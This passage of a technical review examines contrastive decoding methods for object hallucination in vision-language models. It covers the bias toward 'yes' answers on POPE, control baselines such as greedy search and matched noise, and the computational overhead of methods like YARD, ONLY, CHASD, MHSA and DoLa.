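Half of the correct answers in each set are "yes". Without mitigation, the model answered "yes" too rarely on the COCO questions and too often on the GQA questions. Both methods produced more "yes" answers on both sets, which raised accuracy on COCO and lowered it on GQA. Guo and colleagues found the same pattern in their tests of VCD with greedy decoding on this model, where accuracy rose from 88.5% to 89.9% on COCO and fell from 81.5% to 72.0% on GQA.

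The two columns of percentages imply that, on the COCO questions, VCD raised the share of present objects that the model confirmed from 76% to 85%, but also raised the share of absent objects that it wrongly confirmed from 2.1% to 7.8%. VCD therefore made the hallucination that POPE is meant to detect almost four times as common, even though it improved accuracy on the same questions.

The push toward "yes" comes from the run with the noisy picture. On these questions, the noise hid objects that were there, and the model answered "no". VCD's developers had expected noise to make the model name objects that are likely but absent. With noisy pictures alone, it said "yes" to only 28.2% of the COCO questions. Suppose the normal run gives "no" 60% and "yes" 40%, and the noisy run gives them 80% and 20%. VCD's default formula then scores "no" at 0.45 and "yes" at 0.80, so the answer changes to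 "yes" whether or not the object is in the picture.

A different way of weakening the image could push answers the other way. In *BEFORE THE FLIP*, a study of model compression, Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026) replaced LLaVA-1.5-7B's visual tokens on 9,000 POPE questions. The model answered "yes" to 0.6% of the questions when every position held the same average token, and to all of them when the tokens were all zeros. Subtracting the output of a run with all-zero tokens should therefore push answers towards "no".

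### Two sham methods

Yin, Si and Wang then built two methods that produce more "yes" answers without addressing hallucination. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the request. The other changes the answer to "yes" if the probabilities of "yes" and "no" differ by less than a chosen threshold. The table shows accuracy on the COCO questions about random objects, with greedy search throughout.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Qwen-VL |
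|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 86.7% | 85.9% |
| VCD | 88.6% | 89.2% | 87.7% |
| SID | 87.9% | 87.2% | 86.5% |
| Added request | 87.6% | 90.2% | 87.3% |
| Forced "yes" | 89.6% | 90.0% | 88.2% |

Forcing "yes" in close cases beat VCD on all three models, and also on popular and adversarial objects from COCO. On the adversarial GQA questions, where LLaVA-1.5-7B already answers "yes" too often, forcing "yes" lowered accuracy to 76.4%, a larger drop than VCD caused.

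Because the sham methods score the same as VCD, a higher POPE score is not evidence that a model uses the picture better if its share of "yes" answers has also risen. VCD and the sham methods may still work in different ways.

### How the constraint changes sampling

Many papers compare a contrastive method against random sampling rather than greedy search. *Evidence-Calibrated Selective Decoding for Reliable Visual Question Answering* (2026) points out that VCD's original POPE results, including a 5.14-point F1 gain for Qwen-VL, use this comparison. In such a comparison, the plausibility constraint alone can improve the score.

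As an example, Yin, Si and Wang asked LLaVA-1.5-7B whether a picture contained a cell phone. The model assigned a probability of 91.2% to "no", the correct answer, and 8.8% to "yes". Greedy search always outputs "no", while sampling outputs "yes" about once in 11 tries. With β = 0.1, the constraint removes every token whose probability is below a tenth of the top token's, which here is 9.12%. This removes "yes", so sampling always outputs "no" too.

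They describe the constraint as reducing sampling to greedy search, but at this setting it does so only when the model is confident. If "no" had 60% and "yes" 40%, both would stay and sampling would still answer "yes" in four tries out of ten. Their accuracy figures for LLaVA-1.5-7B on COCO show this partial effect:

| Decoding | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 83.6% | 82.4% | 80.2% |
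| Sampling with the constraint alone | 85.4% | 84.1% | 81.8% |
| Sampling with VCD, including the constraint | 87.8% | 85.8% | 81.1% |
| Greedy search without VCD | 87.1% | 85.8% | 83.6% |

The constraint alone closed about half the gap between sampling and greedy search. On random and popular objects, VCD added about two more points, which the push towards "yes" can explain, since the share of "yes" answers also rose. On adversarial objects, VCD did worse than the constraint alone. Switching from sampling to greedy search would have given about the same accuracy as VCD, or better, without a second run.

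The paper's claim that the constraint accounts for nearly all of the gain is too strong. On the GQA questions, the constraint alone added 1.4 points and VCD added 2.0, averaged over three models and three selections of objects.

The contrast did more harm on tests other than POPE. On MME's perception questions, sampling scored 1,282, VCD 1,362, the constraint alone 1,392 and greedy search 1,475. Combining VCD with greedy search lowered the score from 1,475 to 1,390.

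### The same controls for captions

In July 2026, Bendre and colleagues extended these tests to longer text and newer models. They had three models describe 500 COCO photographs and used sampling for VCD and SID. The table shows the CHAIR-S scores.

| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| VCD | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| SID | 51.8% | 29.6% | 33.2% |
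| Constraint alone | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Greedy search | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

Greedy search had the lowest rate on every model. It also had the lowest CHAIR-I, and VCD and SID still did worse than greedy search when β was raised to 0.2. The constraint alone did better than VCD on all three models and better than SID on the two newer ones. These results don't include recall, but greedy search probably didn't get its low scores by leaving objects out, since Zheng and colleagues found that it had higher recall than sampling on LLaVA-1.5.

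Bendre and colleagues tested how close the constraint brings sampling to greedy search by comparing the words of answers to 60 questions about images. They measured similarity as the number of distinct tokens that two answers share, divided by the number of distinct tokens in either. For LLaVA-1.5, the similarity between sampled and greedy answers was 0.34 without the constraint, 0.41 with β = 0.1 and 0.97 with β = 1, which in principle leaves only the most likely token. At the usual setting of β = 0.1, the wording was therefore still far from that of greedy search. Yet on the two newer models, the constraint closed more than 90% of the gap in CHAIR-S between sampling and greedy search. Excluding unlikely words seems to matter more for CHAIR-S than always choosing the most likely one.

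Bendre and colleagues also replaced the contrast with random noise. They measured the average and spread of the adjustments that VCD and SID make to the logits on LLaVA-1.5, then added random numbers with the same average and spread instead, keeping the constraint:

| LLaVA-1.5-7B | CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I |
|---|---|---|
| VCD | 57.2% | 17.4% |
| Noise matched to VCD | 51.4% | 14.1% |
| SID | 51.8% | 15.0% |
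| Noise matched to SID | 51.5% | 15.0% |

The noise contains no information about the picture, so it can't correct anything. It was also weak. For VCD, it typically raised or lowered a token's weight by a factor of about 1.5, so this control is close to sampling with the constraint alone. It still scored two points higher than the constraint alone, probably by chance, because there is no reason for noise to help. Differences of about two points in these results, such as SID's lead over the constraint on LLaVA-1.5, are therefore weak evidence that one method is better. VCD scored almost six points below the noise control, which is harder to attribute to chance.

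### Testing whether the correction depends on hallucination

A useful correction should act differently on false answers and true ones. Bendre and colleagues tested this on 9,000 POPE questions with LLaVA-1.5-7B:

1. They took the questions that the model answered with "yes". About 257 of these answers were hallucinations and 3,453 were correct.
2. For each question, they measured how far the contrast moved the answer from "yes" towards "no".
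3. They calculated how often a randomly chosen hallucination moved further towards "no" than a randomly chosen correct answer.

A perfect correction would score 1, and one unrelated to hallucination would score 0.5. VCD scored 0.523 (confidence interval 0.49 to 0.55), which is indistinguishable from chance. It moved 96.5% of the hallucinated answers further towards "yes". Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) scored 0.639 and SID 0.691, but neither made a useful correction. ICD moved hallucinated and correct answers by almost the same small amount. SID also moved hallucinated answers towards "yes", though less strongly than correct ones.

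A score near 0.5 could also mean that the test is too crude. Bendre and colleagues therefore trained a simple classifier to predict from the model's activations whether the object was present, and built an artificial correction from its predictions. This correction scored 0.885, so the activations contain the necessary information and the test can detect a correction that uses it. VCD makes little use of this information because the noisy run still contains much of it, so the subtraction largely cancels it out.

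For their cheapest control, they replaced the contrast with one constant, b, for all questions:

answer "yes" if (logit of "yes" − logit of "no") + b > 0

With b = 0, this is greedy search, which scored 85.49%. The best constant, b = 0.84, multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 2.3 and scored 86.86%. VCD and ICD each scored 85.04%, and SID scored 85.89%. The researchers chose the best constant on the same questions they scored, which gives it a slight advantage. A stricter comparison sets b to each method's own average shift. VCD's average shift scored 86.48%, so varying the shift from question to question, which is the purpose of the second run, made VCD's answers worse. SID's average shift also beat SID, scoring 86.43%, but ICD scored 0.11 points higher than its average shift.

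For captions, the evidence against SID is weaker than the paper suggests. Bendre and colleagues found that all three methods raised the scores of most hallucinated objects that appeared in the captions. But a word that a method had suppressed would not appear in a caption, so this sample leaves out the methods' successes. Bendre and colleagues avoid this problem by also examining the ten most likely tokens at each step. They expect a good method to raise the scores of real objects among these tokens and lower the scores of hallucinated ones.

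That standard is too strict, because probabilities depend only on differences between logits. If a method raises "carrot" by 1.0 and "fork" by 0.4, "carrot" still gains on "fork". The formula from CONCOR, the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, takes this into account:

contrastive grounding margin = adjustment of the real object − adjustment of the hallucinated object

The table applies the same subtraction to the average adjustments that Bendre and colleagues report for the ten most likely tokens. A positive number means the adjustments favour real objects.

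| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | +0.05 | −0.08 | −0.01 |
| ICD | 0.00 | +0.01 | −0.05 |
| SID | +0.70 | +0.34 | +0.66 |

VCD and ICD hardly distinguish real objects from hallucinated ones. SID favours real objects on all three models, multiplying their odds against hallucinated ones by 1.4 to 2. These figures are averages over many steps, so the real and hallucinated objects may seldom have competed for the same place in a sentence. SID's captions were no better than those from greedy search, but its correction seems to contain some information about the picture.

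### Gains over greedy search

Bendre and colleagues' caption test doesn't show whether a contrastive method combined with greedy search would beat greedy search alone. Several papers have made that comparison for VCD. In one of them, *ASCD*, Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2026) reproduced VCD and ICD with the original papers' settings. The table shows CHAIR-S scores.

| Source | Model | Greedy search | VCD with greedy search |
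|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Aniri and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 53.2% | 56.8% |
| Wang, Aniri and colleagues | LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 31.6% | 37.2% |
| Wang, Aniri and colleagues | Phi2-SigLIP | 29.0% | 39.4% |
| Guo and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49.8% | 58.6% |
| Guo and colleagues | mPLUG-Owl2-7B | 57.8% | 64.4% |
| Guo and colleagues | InstructBLIP-7B | 63.4% | 57.2% |
| Guo and colleagues | InternVL3-8B | 29.2% | 31.4% |
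| Guo and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 36.6% | 32.4% |
| Guo and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B | 57.4% | 26.6% |

VCD made captions worse in six of the nine comparisons. Its gain on InstructBLIP came from captions that mentioned less, as recall fell from 73.7% to 63.5% and CHAIR-I rose. The gains on the two Qwen models are the best evidence for VCD, especially as CHAIR-I fell on both, but those captions may also have named fewer objects. Greedy-search baselines for Qwen2.5-VL also vary widely, with a CHAIR-S of 22.8% in the test by Bendre and colleagues, 31.2% in the one by Wang, Aniri and colleagues, and 36.6% in the one by Guo and colleagues.

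Wang, Aniri and colleagues' own method, ASCD, is also contrastive, and it does beat greedy search. One run strengthens attention to the image in heads that otherwise concentrate on text. The other reduces attention to the most important visual tokens. ASCD then subtracts the second run's scores from the first's in the usual way. With greedy search, it lowered CHAIR-S from 53.2% to 35.6% on LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 31.2% to 24.4% on Qwen2.5-VL. It raised POPE accuracy by about 1.2 points on both models.

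This is good evidence against dismissing all contrastive methods, although the main results omit recall, caption length and the strengthened run by itself. If that run produced most of the gain, the subtraction would be unnecessary and one run would be enough. The paper describes ASCD's overhead as negligible, but its algorithm runs the model twice for each prediction.

Methods that change attention without contrastive decoding can also beat greedy search. *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* (2026) lowered CHAIR-S on LLaVA-1.5-7B from 47.9% to 24.2% and CHAIR-I from 13.6% to 5.9%, and reported an F1 close to that of the best competing methods. The comparison used greedy search throughout, so switching from sampling cannot explain the gain.

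CONCOR, from November 2026, comes closest to a reply to the critics. Chen and colleagues accept that the constraint and a bias towards "yes" can inflate scores, but they argue against judging all contrastive methods alike. Their benchmark uses five-option questions about 2,000 COCO images and compares the two runs' logits before the constraint removes any candidates. Some methods consistently favoured the real object, while others made strong corrections that also introduced more errors. Strengthening the contrast helped some methods and harmed others.

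Chen and colleagues' main example on yes-or-no questions is AvisC, which raised the share of present objects that the model confirmed from 74.4% to 76.0% and lowered the share of absent objects that it wrongly confirmed from 8.1% to 7.0%. A constant shift towards "yes" could not do both, but the constraint alone did in Yin, Si and Wang's sampling test on random COCO objects. Calculated from their accuracy figures, the first share rose from 73.4% to 75.2% and the second fell from 6.2% to 4.4%. If Chen and colleagues' baseline used sampling without the constraint, the constraint could also explain AvisC's gain.

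Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) build on this criticism in *Lost in Contrast*. They found that when nine models used VCD, only three of their 21,816 responses admitted that they couldn't answer. Telling the model that it may answer "unknown" helps less than one might expect, because the instruction often affects the noisy run more than the normal run, and VCD subtracts that effect. Their version keeps the instruction's effect separate from the contrast. On questions from blind people about their own photographs, it scored higher than VCD and the other standard methods on all nine models, counting both correct answers and justified refusals. It requires three runs, so a fair control would be greedy search with the same instruction, which takes only one.

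The two critiques test only VCD, ICD and SID, on models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Neither tests OPERA, PAI or other methods that work mainly on attention. Bendre and colleagues used only one model and one benchmark to test whether corrections depend on hallucination. They also matched the noise on only one model and left ICD out of the caption comparison. The caption results cover only CHAIR's 80 object categories. The critiques are strong evidence against spending extra computation on VCD with LLaVA-1.5, but much weaker evidence about other methods or the newest models.

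### Controls that a claim should pass

Each of these controls needs only one run of the model:

1. **Greedy search.** Use it for both the method and the baseline. For a method built on beam search, use ordinary beam search with the same number of beams. If the application needs varied answers, sample in both cases at the same temperature.
2. **The constraint alone.** Keep the method's β and set α to 0, so that the software discards the same tokens but makes no contrast. Under sampling, only the gain beyond this control can come from the second run.
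3. **Matched noise.** Replace each adjustment with a random number from a distribution with the same average and spread. Repeat the test with several random seeds, because the variation between runs shows how large a gain must be to count.
4. **A constant shift.** For yes-or-no questions, choose the best constant on one set of questions and test it on another. Report errors on present and absent objects separately, together with the share of "yes" answers, which *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) already treats as a bias to correct. For captions, the equivalent is a fixed addition to the logit of the end token.

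## Ways to cut the overhead

A second full run of the model roughly doubles the computation, so researchers have looked for ways to get a similar correction with less. Some methods share most of the computation between the two runs. Others correct only the words or answers that seem likely to be hallucinated, or adjust the model's internal values during an ordinary run. Many of these methods still rely on contrast, and greedy search often does as well as VCD, so a contrastive method that needs less computation is useful only if it also beats greedy search.

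### Sharing most of the computation

*YARD* describes a method in which the normal and weakened branches share the lower layers of the language model and split partway up, like the letter Y. It works like this on LLaVA-1.5-7B:

1. Before deployment, engineers locate certain neurons in the vision encoder that react abnormally strongly to a few squares of a picture. These squares show little of interest, but the encoder seems to store coarse information about the whole picture there.
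2. For each new photograph, the software adds an extra token, called a register token, and moves the strongest activation of each of these neurons onto it.
3. All tokens pass through the first 10 of the 32 layers once.
4. The normal branch then continues with every token, while the weakened branch continues with only the register token and the text.
5. The software combines the two sets of logits with VCD's formula and plausibility constraint.

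In the example of the plate of broccoli, the weakened branch would retain enough information to suggest a meal, but no detail about what lies beside the plate. The subtraction should lower the scores of words like "fork" that score well on that rough information alone.

An answer took 3.2 seconds with YARD, compared with 2.6 seconds without mitigation and 5.1 with VCD. YARD's 23% slowdown is smaller than its design suggests. The weakened branch passes through 22 of the 32 layers at each decode step, so running the branches in turn would make a step about two-thirds longer on the ideal GPU used earlier. Short answers or batching the branches in the upper layers could explain the difference. The timing comparison omits the answer length and hardware, so a developer should repeat it with long answers. YARD has a clear advantage over SID, which also splits the branches partway through, because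 YARD doesn't need attention weights to choose its tokens and can therefore use a fused kernel for both branches.

A later split saves more time but weakens the correction. On Object HalBench, a captioning test scored with CHAIR, splitting after layer 10 lowered CHAIR-S from 27.0% to 19.7%, while splitting after layer 25 lowered it only to 25.0%. A simpler version that splits after layer 10 and leaves out the register token reached 21.7%, so developers could skip the search for special neurons and keep most of the reduction.

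YARD also seems to preserve detail. On AMBER, it lowered CHAIR from 8.3% to 4.6% and raised Cover from 45.0% to 48.9%. The paper says only that it used each model's default decoding settings, which may not mean greedy search. On POPE's adversarial questions about COCO images, YARD scored 82.7%, slightly less than the 83.6% that Yin, Si and Wang measured for the same model with greedy search alone.

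### One pass for both branches

Jo, Bae and Kim (2026), in *Attention-space Contrastive Guidance for Efficient Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs*, make the comparison inside each attention layer, so the model needs only one pass per token. For the newest token, each layer does the following:

1. It calculates the query–key scores for all tokens once, as usual.
2. It turns the scores into weights twice, first with the visual tokens and then without them. This gives a normal output and a text-only output.
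3. It subtracts the text-only output from the normal one. From this difference, it removes the part that points in the same direction as the text-only output.
4. It multiplies what remains by a strength, γ, and adds it to the normal output.

Real outputs are long lists of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If the normal output is (3, 2) and the text-only output is (4, 0), the difference is (−1, 2). Removing the part along (4, 0) leaves (0, 2). With γ = 2.4, the new output is (3, 2) + 2.4 × (0, 2) = (3, 6.8).

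Earlier layers have already mixed information from the picture into the text tokens, so the shortcut of hiding the visual tokens in one layer does not produce a true text-only run. The removal in the third step compensates for this. At about the same F1, CHAIR-I was 4.8% with the removal and 8.8% without it.

The method needs no second KV cache. In principle it doesn't need a stored attention map either, since a fused kernel could process the visual and text tokens separately and then combine the results. On LLaVA-1.5, generating captions took 1.19 times as long as normal with the change in all 32 layers, and 1.05 times as long with it in the first eight. VCD took 1.97 times as long as normal in the same test.

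Jo and colleagues also publish something that most papers leave out, a full range of strengths with F1 and caption length. The recall figures in this table are estimates from F1 and CHAIR-I:

| γ | CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I | F1 | Estimated recall | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 47.4% | 12.8% | 77.8 | 70% | 91.6 |
| 1.9 | 36.4% | 8.6% | 79.3 | 70% | 83.5 |
| 2.4 | 21.0% | 4.8% | 74.4 | 61% | 72.4 |
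| 3.0 | 6.2% | 4.2% | 51.8 | 35% | 25.8 |

Up to about γ = 1.9, the method removes invented objects with almost no loss of recall. Beyond that, captions quickly lose real objects. The recommended setting for LLaVA-1.5 is 2.4, where recall is already falling quickly. Jo and colleagues chose that setting on the same benchmark they use to report their results. Someone who writes captions for blind users would probably do better with 1.9.

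The choice of baseline makes this loss hard to see. In the main comparison, the unmodified model has an F1 of 70.6 and a CHAIR-I of 18.3%, so the recommended setting seems to improve both. In a separate test on clean pictures, the unmodified model has an F1 of 77.6 and a CHAIR-I of 12.1%. The results at γ = 1.0 are close to these clean-picture figures, which suggests that the clean-picture figures are the fairer baseline. Compared with that baseline, the recommended setting lowers F1 by about three points.

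At γ = 2.5, the version that changes only eight layers had a CHAIR-S of 28.0% and an F1 of 77.5 with 78-word captions. The full version had almost the same scores at the same caption length with γ = 2.2.

On yes-or-no questions, the method makes LLaVA-1.5 answer "no" more often. On POPE's adversarial questions, the share of present objects it confirmed fell from 89% to 80%, and the share of absent objects it wrongly confirmed fell from about 31% to 13%. Accuracy rose by four points, but a constant shift towards "no" would also lower both shares, so the constant-shift control is necessary here.

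### One extra layer

ONLY, the method from Wan and colleagues, produces its second prediction with roughly one extra layer of computation:

1. In the first layer, the software measures how widely each attention head spreads its weights over the text and over the picture, using entropy. It divides the text figure by the picture figure.
2. It switches off the heads whose ratio is below the layer's average, then calculates the layer's attention output again from the remaining heads.
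3. It skips the layers in between, adds this output to the input of the last layer's feed-forward part, and obtains a second set of logits that depends more on the text.
4. It adds up the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. If the total is at least 0.2, it subtracts the second logits as VCD does. If the total is smaller, it adds three times the second logits to the normal ones.

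By a rough count, ONLY makes the GPU read 4% of the model's parameters a second time, which fits the measured slowdown of 7%. Peak memory rose by only 6 MB. ONLY needs attention weights from a single layer, so the other 31 layers could keep a fused attention kernel.

The addition in the fourth step makes the results hard to interpret. It applies when the two sets of probabilities are nearly the same, so it roughly multiplies the normal logits by four. Two words with probabilities of 60% and 40% would end up at about 84% and 16%. This moves sampling much closer to greedy search, whatever the second logits contain, and Wan and colleagues use sampling as their baseline.

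More than half of ONLY's gain over sampling appears to come from the addition. With a limit of 64 tokens, the ONLY paper reports a CHAIR-S of 26.2% with sampling, 23.5% with ONLY when the addition is switched off, and 20.0% with the complete method. Choosing the heads carefully made little difference, since setting the first layer's attention to the picture to zero gave 21.2%. Published figures for greedy search on this model at the same limit vary too much, from 20.6% to 28.0%, to show whether ONLY would beat it.

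Wan and colleagues do not report recall or length for these captions. The evidence on detail is a GPT-4V rating, which rose from 6.20 to 7.13 on a test of only 24 images.

### Acting only when needed

Most words in a caption carry little risk of hallucination, so a method can save time by correcting only the doubtful ones. Its cost is then:

relative cost = 1 + detector cost + share triggered × correction cost

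The computation for detection and for correction is measured in multiples of the normal computation for one token or one answer. VCD has no detector and corrects every token with one more pass, so it needs 1 + 0 + 1 × 1 = 2 times the normal computation. If a method made the same correction for 20% of tokens and its detector added no computation, it would need 1.2 times the normal computation.

*CHASD* (Huang, Zhang and Luo, 2026) uses a detector that needs almost no extra computation. The method runs the weakened branch only when the most likely token has a probability below 50%. If "fork" leads with 40%, the software finds the 10% of visual tokens that receive the most attention in the last layer, adds noise to those parts of the photograph, and runs the model on the altered picture. It then applies VCD's formula. If "fork" has 60%, the software accepts it without running the weakened branch.

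Skipping tokens leaves the weakened branch without their keys and values. If the branch last ran at the word "plate" and has to run again after "A plate of food with broccoli and a", it has none for the words in between. With one fixed noisy picture, as in VCD, the software could process all the missing words in a single pass. On the ideal GPU, that takes about as long as one ordinary decode step, because the GPU reads the parameters only once.

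CHASD cannot use this shortcut, because it puts the noise in a different place each time. The keys and values from an earlier noisy picture no longer apply, so the model needs a new prefill over the altered picture and all the text so far. Huang and colleagues do not explain how their software handles the cache. They estimate the relative computation as 1 plus the share of tokens that trigger a correction, as if a correction took no longer than a normal decode step. On the ideal GPU, a prefill takes about seven times as long as a decode step, so CHASD would be slower than VCD on captions if it corrected more than about one token in seven.

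Huang and colleagues timed the method only on POPE, where it took 1,069 seconds, compared with 1,073 for VCD and 564 for the unmodified model. Even with the gate, the method was barely faster than VCD. They also write that the gate saves over 50% of the time compared with correcting every token. If so, the version without a gate takes almost four times as long as the unmodified model, which is consistent with a correction that takes a lot of computation.

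The accuracy gain in the same test is also doubtful. CHASD scored 83.2% on adversarial COCO questions, compared with 76.7% for a baseline labelled as greedy search, but that baseline is far below the 83.6% that Yin, Si and Wang reported. On LLaVA-1.5's captions, CHASD lowered CHAIR-S from 49.6% to 47.0% but raised CHAIR-I slightly, from 14.0% to 14.2%.

A gate that relies on probability also misses confident errors. *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* shows that models often give hallucinated words a high probability, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. A trained detector can use more information, but it takes longer to run.

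### The price of detection

*MHSA* trains two small networks, a detector and a corrector, and leaves the vision-language model unchanged. For a yes-or-no question, it works as follows:

1. The model runs normally, and the software collects the attention that the answer token pays to each visual token in every head and layer. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this makes 112,896 numbers.
2. The detector classifies the pattern as hallucinated or not.
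3. If it flags the answer, the corrector calculates a change for each of the numbers.
4. The software puts the corrected attention into the model and calculates the answer again.

On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MHSA corrected 12.3% of answers, and the average time per answer rose by 43%. If a correction takes about as long as one normal answer, the formula gives:

1.43 = 1 + detector cost + 0.123 × 1

On this estimate, detection adds about 31% to the time for every answer, including those it doesn't flag, while the corrections add only 12%. A likely reason is that the software has to obtain attention weights from all the layers, which rules out ordinary fused kernels. Flagging fewer answers would save little time, but a detector that used fewer layers might save much more.

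*Efficient Contrastive Decoding* runs its detector at every step and uses the result directly, so it needs neither a second run nor a separate correction. The detector is a set of decision trees that estimates how likely a candidate token is to be a hallucination. It uses the token's position, its probability according to each layer, and the attention to the picture, among other figures. The software then calculates:

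new score = (1 + α) × log of the token's probability − α × log of its hallucination estimate

With α = 1, each token's value is proportional to its squared probability divided by the estimate. If "fork" has a probability of 40% and an estimate of 0.8, its value is 0.20. If "carrot" has a probability of 35% and an estimate of 0.1, its value is 1.23, so "carrot" ranks well above "fork".

Captions from LLaVA-1.5 took 3.6 seconds with this method, 2.7 without it and 5.3 with VCD. The detector therefore adds about 33% to the captioning time, close to the estimate for MHSA. On AMBER, the method lowered CHAIR from 10.0% to 7.0%, while Cover fell only from 52.0% to 51.2%. It removed two to three false mentions for each true one, by the rough calculation used earlier for CHAIR scores and recall.

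The results on COCO look even better, but their "coverage" column is wrong. It equals 100% minus CHAIR-I in every row, so it measures precision and doesn't show whether objects were lost. The baseline also uses sampling, so it is unclear how much of the gain greedy search would provide.

The detector's training data is another weakness. It comes from captions of COCO images, and CHAIR marked the hallucinated objects in those captions. Many of these marks are false alarms, so the detector may have learned to penalise real objects that COCO's annotators left out.

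### Changing an ordinary run

Activation steering requires little computation during decoding because engineers compute the steering vector in advance, and the software only has to add it to the activations at each step. In a model with 32 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, this takes about 131,000 additions per token, compared with roughly 14 billion operations for the rest of the pass. The 9% slowdown that Liu and colleagues measured for the steering method VTI must therefore come almost entirely from software overhead.

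Some steering methods add more overhead. Jo and colleagues list VISTA as needing three passes and found that it took 1.98 times as long as normal. They also had to search for new settings, because earlier reports had found that the official ones did not reproduce VISTA's published results. The best strength was 0.15 for captions and 0.01 for yes-or-no questions, so an application that handles both would need to tell them apart and switch settings. Even then, captions produced with VISTA or VTI leave out many real objects.

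Prefill-time intervention changes the KV cache once, after the model has processed the picture and the request, and then lets it generate text normally. The reported time is less than 1.02 times the normal one. This is plausible because the ideal GPU could read and rewrite LLaVA-1.5's 350 MiB cache for a 700-token prompt in under a millisecond, while the whole answer takes 1.9 seconds. Later steps need no extra code and can use fused kernels. However, a single change at the start can't be adjusted to what the model writes afterwards.

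RVSD is designed to offset the overhead of its correction by leaving most of the visual tokens out of the computation until it needs some of them. Liu and colleagues report practically no added time, although their baseline is slow enough that a few extra milliseconds per token could go unnoticed.

Leaving out visual tokens shortens a decode step by less than 3% for a single user, because reading the whole cache takes only 0.4 of the step's 14.4 milliseconds on the ideal GPU. With 32 users, reading the cache takes nearly half of the step, so the saving could be substantial. It would also be larger for models that use thousands of visual tokens. The memory saving is less certain, because the software has to keep the tokens somewhere if it may need them again.

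### Preparation and newer models

Timings leave out the work a method requires before it can run. The table lists this work for the six methods above that introduce a new design for contrast or detection. The times are for LLaVA-1.5, except for MHSA.

| Method | Relative time | Preparation and access | Newest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| YARD | 1.23 | Finding neurons in the vision encoder | Qwen3-VL |
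| Attention-space guidance | 1.05 to 1.19 | New attention code, strength tuned for each model | LLaVA-1.5 |
| ONLY | 1.07 | Attention weights from one layer, threshold set for each model | LLaVA-NeXT, yes-or-no questions only |
| CHASD | 1.90 | Attention weights from the last layer | Qwen2.5-VL, yes-or-no questions only |
| MHSA | 1.43 (Qwen2.5-VL) | Two trained networks, attention weights from all layers | Qwen2.5-VL |
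| Efficient Contrastive Decoding | 1.33 | A trained detector, attention weights from all layers | LLaVA-1.5 |

All six need access to the model's internals, which developers usually lack with a closed model.

MHSA requires the most preparation. Its corrector has three layers, but the first and last handle one number for each combination of the model's layers, heads and visual tokens. For LLaVA-1.5, that comes to about 604 million parameters, almost a tenth of the size of the language model. The networks also need a fixed number of visual tokens, so MHSA shrinks every picture for Qwen2.5-VL to 336 by 336 pixels. This may make small print, such as the dose on a medicine bottle, unreadable.

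MHSA is also the only one of the six with recall figures for captions from a newer model, and the results differ between two sets of photographs. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B on Flickr30k, CHAIR-I fell from 16.4% to 9.2% and recall from 86.6% to 83.3%. For every 100 object mentions, there were about eight fewer false ones and three fewer true ones. On COCO, where only 5.7% of mentions were false without MHSA, CHAIR-I fell to 5.2% and recall from 56.4% to 55.1%. MHSA removed about three true mentions there for each false one. In captions, it acts only on words from CHAIR's object list, so these scores don't measure its effect on other objects.

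YARD's gains shrink on newer models too. On Object HalBench, it lowered CHAIR-S from 20.5% to 11.0% on LLaVA-NeXT, but only from 8.7% to 7.5% on Qwen3-VL-4B and from 7.9% to 7.3% on Qwen3-VL-8B. The paper reports neither coverage nor running times for these models. If YARD slowed Qwen3-VL-8B by 23%, as it did LLaVA-1.5, a developer would accept that slowdown on every caption to prevent an error in about one caption out of 170.

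## The same costs in text-only language models

A text-only model can answer from what it learned in training or from a document in its prompt. When it answers from training, the prompt is usually short, so decode steps take most of the time. A document, like an image, can fill thousands of tokens, so a second run that includes it needs another long prefill and another large cache.

### DoLa: two predictions from one pass

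Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, describe a contrastive method for answers from memory that needs only one pass per token. It uses the way a prediction develops from layer to layer. In their example about the capital of Washington State, "Seattle" has a similar probability throughout the model, while "Olympia", the right answer, gains probability in the upper layers. At each step, DoLa works like this:

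1. The software runs the model normally and keeps the activations from every second layer within a chosen range.
2. It applies the model's output layer to each set of activations, which gives an early prediction for each of these layers.
3. It selects the early prediction that differs most from the final one.
4. It applies the plausibility constraint, then subtracts the early log-probabilities from the final ones.

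Suppose the final layer gives "Seattle" 45% and "Olympia" 35%, and the early layer gives them 50% and 5%. Subtracting logarithms is equivalent to dividing probabilities, so "Seattle" scores 0.9 and "Olympia" scores 7. The subtraction corresponds to a λ of 1, twice VCD's default strength.

DoLa increased the time per token by 1% to 8% on four sizes of LLaMA, and on the smallest it added about 150 MB to peak memory. On the newer Llama-3.1-8B, the increase was 11% in *Look Before You Leap* (Ryu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) and 16% in *PruneCD* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Much of the difference between the older and newer models comes from a faster baseline. DoLa added 2.6 ms per token to LLaMA-7B's 45.4 ms, and 2.8 ms to the 25.0 ms that Llama-3.1-8B took in Ryu and colleagues' test. DoLa can use a fused attention kernel because it doesn't need attention maps. A variant in *Attention-Guided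 Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) could lose this advantage because it uses attention to choose the early layer.

However, the early predictions may contain little information. Yu and colleagues measured an average entropy of 11.75 for these predictions on Llama-3.1-8B, close to the 11.76 that equal probabilities for all of the model's roughly 128,000 tokens would give. Subtracting nearly the same number from every token's score hardly changes the ranking, so DoLa with greedy search should often choose the same word as greedy search alone.

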